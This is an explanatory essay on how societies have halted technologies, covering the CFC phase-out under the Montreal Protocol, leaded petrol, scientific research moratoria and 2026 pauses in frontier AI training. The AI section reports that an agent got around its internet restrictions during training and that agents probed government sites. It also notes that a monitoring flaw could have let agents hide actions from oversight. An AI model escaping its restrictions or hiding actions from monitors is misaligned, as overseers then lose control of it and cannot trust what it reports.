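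Engineers at General Motors developed CFCs in 1928 as a safe refrigerant. The gases do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers also put them in spray cans and insulating foam and used them to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were stable enough to drift intact into the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it takes an oxygen atom from one, loses it and then reacts with another. NOAA (2026), the American oceanic and atmospheric agency, explains that the damage is worst over Antarctica because a ring of winds there traps air cold enough to form clouds, and reactions on the cloud particles speed up the destruction. British scientists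 reported a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica in 1985.

Around twenty companies made nearly all the CFCs sold outside the communist countries. Five were American, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the world market and half of the American one. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at $2.7 billion a year. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could survive without them.

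### What the Montreal Protocol required

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Under its modest original terms, rich members would freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s.

The treaty limits each member's production and consumption, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a company can cut whichever chemicals are cheapest to give up. A limit on consumption alone would have let factories go on producing for export, while a limit on production alone would have left importing countries dependent on a few foreign sellers and given them a reason to build their own factories.

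Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30. Its official consumption is 90 tonnes. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If all 30 tonnes went to such countries, the exporter's official consumption would be 120 tonnes, and it would have to use 30 tonnes less at home to get back to 90. In 1990, members agreed to ban these exports outright, also from 1993.

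The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* already required every member to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1 January 1990. The treaty also provided for bans on products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Without these rules, a country could have stayed out, attracted the factories that members were closing and sold to their former customers. CoCom's members had worried constantly that someone else would make the sale they refused. Under the ozone treaty, the biggest customers had promised not to buy from outsiders. The treaty took effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so an outsider lost most of its market from the start. South Korea, which made CFCs and exported many appliances, joined in 1992, apparently in large part because it feared the trade bans.

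Trade bans were less of a threat to China and India, which had huge home markets and could make CFCs themselves. Chinese factories were already making millions of refrigerators a year. Both governments refused to join the treaty unless somebody paid for the change. The treaty had given developing countries an extra ten years to meet each deadline, and in 1990 its members added a Multilateral Fund, which covers the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund's first budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

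The fund later paid producers directly to shut down. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants in stages. Buying out a factory is an unusually effective way to close a supply chokepoint because the owner has no reason to reopen it elsewhere and stops being paid if it misses a target.

Rich countries have lately become less generous. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

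Exemptions helped keep countries from leaving the treaty over a few difficult uses. Members could keep making CFCs for asthma inhalers until manufacturers had tested other propellants, and rich countries could slightly exceed their production limits to supply poor ones. The treaty also exempts feedstocks, the chemicals that a factory uses up in making something else. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of these would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the figure at about 3.6%, and the use of feedstocks is growing. They estimate that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The feedstock exemption probably helped to get the treaty signed, but it has become one of the treaty's more serious faults.

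The members also agreed on a way to tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Panels of scientists and engineers report regularly on the state of the ozone layer and on which uses have workable alternatives. If two-thirds of the members then vote for a faster schedule for a chemical already on the list, the new schedule binds all of them. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify.

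| Meeting | Limit on CFCs in rich countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 |

Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. A company that invested early in substitutes could expect the rules to force its slower competitors to switch too, which made the investment less risky.

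### What happened to the chemicals and the ozone

World consumption of CFCs, weighted by the damage they do, fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 tonnes in 2001. From 2010, production for ordinary use was legal only for the last exempted purposes, mainly inhalers. In November 2026 the head of the Ozone Secretariat said countries had phased out 99.5% of all ozone-depleting substances, a figure that excludes feedstocks. By the standard of the earlier cases, this was a worldwide halt.

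The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs last for decades in the air. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

A single year's ozone hole is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because the ring of winds around Antarctica was unusually strong. Paul Newman of the University of Maryland, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, said in the NOAA announcement that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.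 WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared.

### Did DuPont have the substitutes already?

Sceptics of the treaty think it worked because the main producer had something more profitable to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's self-interest, along with the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation, shaped the agreement. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international limits promised DuPont and a few other companies a new market with higher margins.

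The producers also stood to make a windfall on CFCs because of the limits. When every producer has to cut output at once, the price rises, much as it would under a cartel. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected that the five American producers would make about $7 billion from the treaty and the resulting shortages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover some of this money.

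DuPont's decisions only partly fit the sceptics' account. The company looked for substitutes in the 1970s and identified several, but it cut back the research around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. The new compounds would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were legal. In 1986, with treaty negotiations approaching, DuPont publicly supported an international limit and said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created demand for them. European producers, which had done less research on substitutes, resisted a limit for longer and suspected DuPont of hiding a finished product.

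DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out six months after governments signed the treaty. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a hostile study by Greenpeace, quotes the letter. Later that month a panel of scientists reported that the Northern Hemisphere had already lost 1.7% to 3% of its ozone. DuPont then announced, three weeks after the letter, that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

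Once DuPont had decided to stop selling CFCs, it had good reason to want its competitors to stop at the same time. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, a company executive gave the turn of the century as its target for stopping and urged all nations to ratify the treaty faster and consider strengthening it.

At this point the company estimated that substitutes for use in refrigeration, the most important application, were at least five years away. The leading candidate was HFC-134a, a related compound without chlorine. Chemists had known of it for decades, but nobody had made it in bulk, finished testing its toxicity or found a lubricant that worked with it in a compressor. The first commercial plants opened around the end of 1990.

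The order of events suggests that the treaty and the substitutes each helped bring about the other, and that the treaty had the larger effect. World production of CFCs dipped after the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, then climbed back by the mid-1980s, so the companies were not going to give up the business on their own. But the negotiators would have had a much harder time if DuPont had found no promising compounds. The original target was also low enough to meet largely with existing methods. European spray cans could switch to other propellants, and fifteen makers of foam food containers pledged in April 1988 to convert by the end of that year, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported. Governments did not agree to eliminate CFCs until June 1990, when the HFC-134a plants were nearly ready.

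Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes what followed as a global race among the producers to capture the market for replacements. HFCs, which were among the successful replacements, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to cut them as well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

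### Catching illegal CFC-11

The treaty's hardest test of enforcement began after legal production had ended. CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to blow insulating foam, should have been declining steadily in the air. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed since about 2013, suggesting that emissions had risen. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but it could not easily explain an increase, so someone was probably making the gas again.

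Finding the source took another year. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations recorded spikes in CFC-11 above the background level when the wind blew from an area with a source. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air in each spike had been, and then to work out which pattern of emissions best matched all the readings. They traced 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China* reported.

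Air samples can't show which factory released a gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers in 2018, and 18 of the 21 companies it spoke to admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better. China's government disputed the scale of the problem but began inspecting plants and prosecuting offenders.

| CFC-11 emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China | World |
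|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 average | 7,200 | About the 2019 level |
| 2014–2017 average | About 15,000 | Higher |
| 2018 | Falling | 70,000 |
| 2019 | 5,000 | 52,000 |

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. Science News attributes about 60% of the decline to eastern China. NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* notes that emissions began to fall shortly after scientists disclosed the problem. This timing is good evidence that the disclosure led producers to stop, since they had no other obvious reason to stop then.

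The system was still slow and incomplete. The cheating went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and nobody located the source of the rest of the increase, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station upwind or downwind of them. At the meeting in November 2026, the members discussed new stations, mainly for the Global South, and stronger measures against illegal trade, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they failed to agree on either.

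### The black market of the 1990s

Two decades earlier, smugglers had found an easier way to get around the treaty, by bringing CFCs into the United States from countries that still made them. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for ordinary use by 1996, but tens of millions of American cars had air conditioners designed for CFC-12, and converting one could cost hundreds of dollars. The American tax, which reached $5.35 a pound in 1995, widened the gap between the legal price and the price abroad. Russia had missed its deadline and was still producing CFCs, and factories in China and India could operate legally until 2010.

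Traders labelled new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which the treaty allowed countries to import, or declared that a shipment was only passing through and then sold it locally. Customs agents in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among the port's contraband. Rough estimates of the worldwide illegal trade in the mid-1990s ran as high as 38,000 tonnes a year.

The smugglers were diverting gas that some factory had made legally, or at least openly, whereas the Chinese foam makers were buying from secret plants. Air measurements could not have exposed the smuggling, because a tonne of CFC-12 has much the same effect on the atmosphere whether it leaks from a car in Florida or one in Russia, and there was plenty of legal production to hide it. Customs officers and tax investigators had to catch the smugglers shipment by shipment. By 2013, however, no country was supposed to be making CFC-11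 for foam, so scientists could treat an unexplained rise in emissions as a sign of cheating.

The black market shrank mainly because Western governments paid to close the Russian plants at the end of 2000 and the old cars wore out. Smuggling let some owners in rich countries keep using CFCs for several more years, but it never threatened the phase-out, because no one was building new equipment that needed the gas.

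### Leaded petrol

Having few producers does not by itself end a technology quickly. Oil refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and the lead in exhaust fumes poisoned people for decades. Thomas Midgley, who also led the work on CFCs, discovered this use. By the 2000s the only significant producer left was Innospec, which had a plant at Ellesmere Port in England.

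Countries gave up leaded petrol without anyone closing that chokepoint. They did so one at a time, starting with Japan in the 1980s, often because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean car exhaust. The UN Environment Programme began a worldwide campaign against leaded petrol in 2002. Most of Africa had stopped using it by 2006 and most of Asia and the Pacific by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*, but a few countries carried on for years.

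Innospec had little reason to hurry refineries into giving up its lead additive. DuPont expected to sell its customers a replacement for CFCs, but a refinery that stopped using lead usually upgraded its equipment and no longer needed the additive. In 2010 Innospec admitted bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. A British export ban might have ended the trade sooner, although the remaining refineries would have needed time and money to make good petrol without lead.

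Innospec closed its motor-fuel lead business in mid-2020. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, used up its stocks in July 2021, as UNEP (2021) confirmed. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and Innospec continues to make the lead additive for them.

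## Research moratoria by scientists, funders and laboratories

A research moratorium is an agreed or ordered stop to certain experiments, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Scientists have sometimes used moratoria to try to stop a line of research before an industry formed around it, whereas governments had to force CFC makers out of a business they had run for half a century.

A moratorium depends on control over things that researchers need. Funders can withhold grants, a university's safety or ethics committee can refuse approval, journals can decline to publish, and colleagues can shun anyone who goes ahead. An academic career depends on all of these, so they give the research community fairly strong control over its own members. They are weak against anyone who has private money and no need to publish, such as a start-up or a military laboratory, and against researchers in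 countries that have not joined the moratorium.

Journals have the least control because they act only after the experiment. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Even if the journals had refused to publish, the two teams would still have had the viruses and known how to make them.

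### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed a method of splicing foreign DNA into bacteria that was simple enough for many laboratories to use.

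In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, acting for the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin production that their strains did not already have. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution about inserting other animal DNA, and asked for no restrictions on the rest of the field. Boyer, Cohen and James Watson all signed, so the people asking for the pause included those best placed to do the experiments.

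Cohen also controlled something close to a physical chokepoint. Many laboratories wanted his plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries foreign genes into bacteria, and he sent it only to researchers who promised not to use it with tumour viruses or to create new combinations of antibiotic resistance. This restriction could not have worked for long, because any laboratory with the plasmid could grow more of it in bacteria, and other suitable plasmids soon became available.

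The signatories had called for an international conference to decide what should happen next, which gave the pause an end point. About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and replaced the pause with safety rules graded by risk. Experiments they considered nearly harmless needed only ordinary good practice. Riskier ones needed safety cabinets and rooms kept at low pressure so air would leak in rather than out. For some of these, researchers also had to use strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, an idea championed by the biologist Sydney Brenner. A few experiments, such as cloning genes from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits.

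The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made the scheme a condition of its grants in June 1976. It began relaxing the rules within three years, as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

There is no known breach of the 1974 deferral of certain recombinant DNA experiments. It lasted only seven months, few laboratories had yet mastered the method, and rivals paused at the same time, so nobody lost a discovery by complying. The scientists also feared that Congress would write stricter rules if they did not write their own.

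In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the later rules while competing to be the first to clone the gene for insulin. They used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again with an approved one.

Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was bringing genetic engineering into its secret work on biological weapons. Outsiders don't know whether the Soviet Union carried out any of the deferred experiments during the seven-month moratorium.

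Watson soon decided that the danger was imaginary and the pause was a mistake. The relaxation of the rules suggests he was largely right about the danger, but nobody had the evidence in 1974, and getting some was worth a seven-month delay.

### The American pause on virus experiments

The ferret experiments led to a voluntary pause of the same kind. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised that for 60 days they would not try to make H5N1 more transmissible. They waited a year instead, while governments decided what to require of them.

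The next pause came from the US government, which paid for much of the work. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories disclosed a series of safety lapses, including an accident that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily.

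The pause affected 21 projects. Agencies could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security, and NIH exempted ten projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 stayed on hold for about three years, until December 2017, when NIH lifted the pause and the government began sending such proposals to a special review panel. Privately funded laboratories and foreign governments could carry on as before.

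The scope of the pause was also open to dispute. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether it covered a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth argued that its altered bat coronaviruses fell outside the definition. NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if any altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one altered virus had made mice sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH controlled the funding but relied on the researchers it funded to report when they had crossed the limit.

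President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 went further than the 2014 pause, which applied to three groups of viruses. It covered any dangerous pathogen or toxin, and NIH reportedly flagged dozens of projects that summer, some of them on tuberculosis. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it at home until the White House could write a new policy. Violators can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The White House missed its 120-day deadline for the new policy, leaving the scope of the suspension unsettled. Trump also told officials to draw up a strategy for research without federal funding, since neither pause could restrict such work.

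### Heritable genome editing

In 2012 scientists developed CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, which made it much easier to edit human embryos. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. They did not say who would decide whether that consensus existed.

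In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. Neither twin had the natural mutation he was trying to imitate, so it is unclear whether they are resistant.

None of the research community's controls stopped He Jiankui. Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own money and used a forged ethics approval. Journals turned down his paper, but by then the gene-edited twins had been born. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none alerted the public. The threat of disgrace seems not to have deterred him because he expected fame.

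Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. A court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan (about $430,000). His university had already dismissed him. China made implanting edited embryos a crime from 2021. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but the health ministry called the idea premature and he did not go ahead.

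In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a moratorium with a clearer end. No country would allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, any country could allow it if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and judged that its people broadly agreed. Governments did not adopt the plan. In May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium.

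By the end of 2025 nobody had reported another edited baby. That is a good record given how many fertility clinics there are and how cheap CRISPR is, but the moratorium isn't the only reason for it. Most parents who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by testing their embryos and choosing a healthy one, so few of them need editing. The stronger temptation is to enhance healthy children, and investors have begun to take an interest. At least three American start-ups were working towards embryo editing by late 2025, and one of them, Preventive, had raised $30 million, enough to work without a grant from NIH.

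### Stopping before the technology exists

Researchers on mirror life have tried to stop much earlier. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it either. The scientists published a 299-page technical report with the warning and advised funders not to support attempts to create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

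The scientists who called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria thought that nobody could build one for at least a decade. Some had been working towards one themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the work. Scientists lose very little by waiting at this stage, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to sell and those who abandon the attempt can still do useful related work.

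The harder decisions are about the intermediate steps. Mirror proteins might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine inside a cell that assembles proteins, would make them easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a whole mirror cell. Researchers have disagreed about whether to build a mirror ribosome. If they do, the moratorium will depend on fewer obstacles, and overcoming each of those will also have useful applications.

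For decades most climate scientists avoided studying geoengineering, although AI Impacts put its possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. The taboo broke in 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, published an essay in favour of studying it. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. The field was so small that one prestigious scientist could do a lot to weaken the norm.

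Experiments outdoors have been much harder to carry out than studies on paper:

- In 2012 British researchers on a project called SPICE cancelled a test in which they would have sprayed water from a balloon a kilometre up, after a dispute over a patent application and concern that there were no rules for such work.
- In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in northern Sweden, which would only have tested equipment and released nothing. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of the region, and environmental groups had objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. Harvard ended the project, SCoPEx, in 2024.
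- In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped University of Washington researchers from spraying sea salt off the deck of a retired aircraft carrier to study how clouds might be brightened, although the city's own consultants had found no measurable risk to health.

None of these tests could have changed the climate. Opponents feared that small experiments would lead to larger ones and weaken the case for cutting emissions. They also argued that nobody had shown the technology to be safe. AI Impacts points out that the lack of evidence is partly a result of stopping research that might have provided it.

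The restraint has held best among universities, which care about their reputations. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking permission. Mexico's government said it would ban such experiments, and the company continued in the United States, selling "cooling credits" to fund its flights. In October 2025 a more serious company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. Some of the work has therefore moved from researchers who publish their results to companies that may prefer to keep theirs private.

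Public funders have also begun to change their minds. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, committed about £57 million to research in the field, including some small outdoor tests.

AI Impacts doubts that a taboo of this kind would work on AI, because the field is no longer young and thousands of people have already built their careers on it.

### Pauses in AI development

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. It asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not agree to one. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the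 AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company earlier that month.

No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing its plans rather than agreeing to the request. The signatories had nothing to withhold from AI companies, which raise their own money, approve their own experiments and can do without journals. Concern for their reputation was the only remaining source of pressure on the companies, and many of their customers and investors wanted them to go faster.

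OpenAI later wrote a condition for stopping into its own rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes a promise to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and notes that the commitment is voluntary. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, management can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

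#### August 2026

Two events led to a pause in the summer of 2026. In July, a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up, involved OpenAI's models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined from preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause applied to the latest models intended for release, and staff used the time to strengthen their research systems, test them against attacks and extend monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, to start only after smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended and that the safeguards worked.

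OpenAI described the security work as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic, its closest rival, did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

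Altman then raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) expected agreement to be difficult.

#### September 2026

On 20 September an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and then extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of those models with tools. The pause lasted until 1 October.

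IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's two conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to complete further "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to defeat its own defences). OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) quotes a looser condition, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged.

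To meet the second condition, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed these flaws before it restarted training, and that it now bars internet access during training.

The conditions were specific, but the same company wrote them, tested them and declared them satisfied. Outside scrutiny has been limited. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to Reuters.

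OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This would turn an occasional pause into a regular checkpoint, much as the Asilomar rules replaced the 1974 deferral. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it had not yet reached.

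OpenAI also says that the September pause was a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has disclosed that it delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by six weeks, and it says the delay was not a response to an incident.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that shared standards would keep the more careful companies from falling behind. One measure they suggested is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between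 laboratories and misses some of what makes recent models capable. Altman and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits, whereas proposals for an enforced international pause rely on controlling chips.

### Who waits, and until when

| Pause | Who had to hold back | Cost of waiting | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The few laboratories with the method | Seven months, shared with rivals | An international conference |
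| Bird flu, 2012–13 | 39 researchers | A year, shared with rivals | 60 days at first, then new government rules |
| US virus funding, 2014–17 | 21 projects, 10 later exempted | About three years for 11 teams | A new federal review policy |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Any fertility clinic with CRISPR | Small for most, but the first to do it could expect fame | Safety and social consensus, with no one to judge them |
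| Mirror life, since 2024 | A few specialised laboratories | Very little so far | Compelling evidence of safety |
| Outdoor geoengineering tests | A few research teams and start-ups | Lost evidence about a possibly valuable technology | None in general |
| AI open letter, 2023 | Every leading AI laboratory | Revenue and a place in the race | At least six months |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | One company | 11 days, not shared with rivals | Gap closed and further testing complete |

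A moratorium is easier to arrange among a few participants, mainly because they can watch one another and agree on terms. But the recombinant DNA and bird flu researchers were also competitors, and they accepted a pause because it applied to all of them at once. OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would pause too, which probably explains why its pauses were so short. Condon reports that in September, while OpenAI was paused, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

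The condition for ending a pause affects whether people are willing to stop at all. Berg's colleagues knew a conference was planned. The genome-editing summit set a condition that no researcher could ever show he had met, so impatient researchers had little reason to wait. A date alone is not much better, since the 2023 letter would have let training resume after six months even if nobody had learned anything. The conditions for the 2014 funding pause and OpenAI's September pause were more useful because they required specific work to be finished. The evidence is too limited to say how much this matters, and the pauses with the clearest endings were also mostly the shortest, so they had less time to fail.

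A level of compliance that is good enough for one technology can also be far too low for another. He Jiankui's breach directly affected three children, and the norm against editing embryos survived it. AI Impacts point out that most past technologies carried risks that grew with the amount in use, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria fear the same of a single escaped organism. In either case, one researcher as determined as He Jiankui would be enough to defeat the moratorium.

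## Refusing permission, land or electricity

He Jiankui could hide his work because editing an embryo takes only a laboratory and a few colleagues. Nobody can hide an airliner, a nuclear power station or a large data centre, and their owners need permission to use them. An aviation authority decides where an aircraft can fly, and a nuclear regulator decides whether a reactor can start. A town council decides what can be built on a site, and a utility decides whether to supply electricity. Any of them can stop a project by refusing, without controlling the knowledge, the parts or the money.

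Large, fixed and noisy installations are the easiest to stop this way. A large one usually needs several permissions, so its opponents have several chances to block it. The owner of a fixed one can't move it after a refusal, and investors who fear losing everything to a late refusal may never fund the first step. Noise gives the neighbours a reason to object, and unlike most of the technology's future customers, they can vote where the decision is made.

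### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a crack like thunder. This sonic boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so a flight from New York to Los Angeles could disturb people all the way across the country. In 1964 the US government tested whether the public would tolerate the booms by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for six months. At the end, 27% of the residents it surveyed said they could never learn to live with the noise.

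The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, except for authorised flights such as tests. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency limited speed rather than noise because researchers could not then identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. A 1978 rule also required supersonic aircraft flying to or from American airports to prevent their booms from reaching American soil while they were over the sea.

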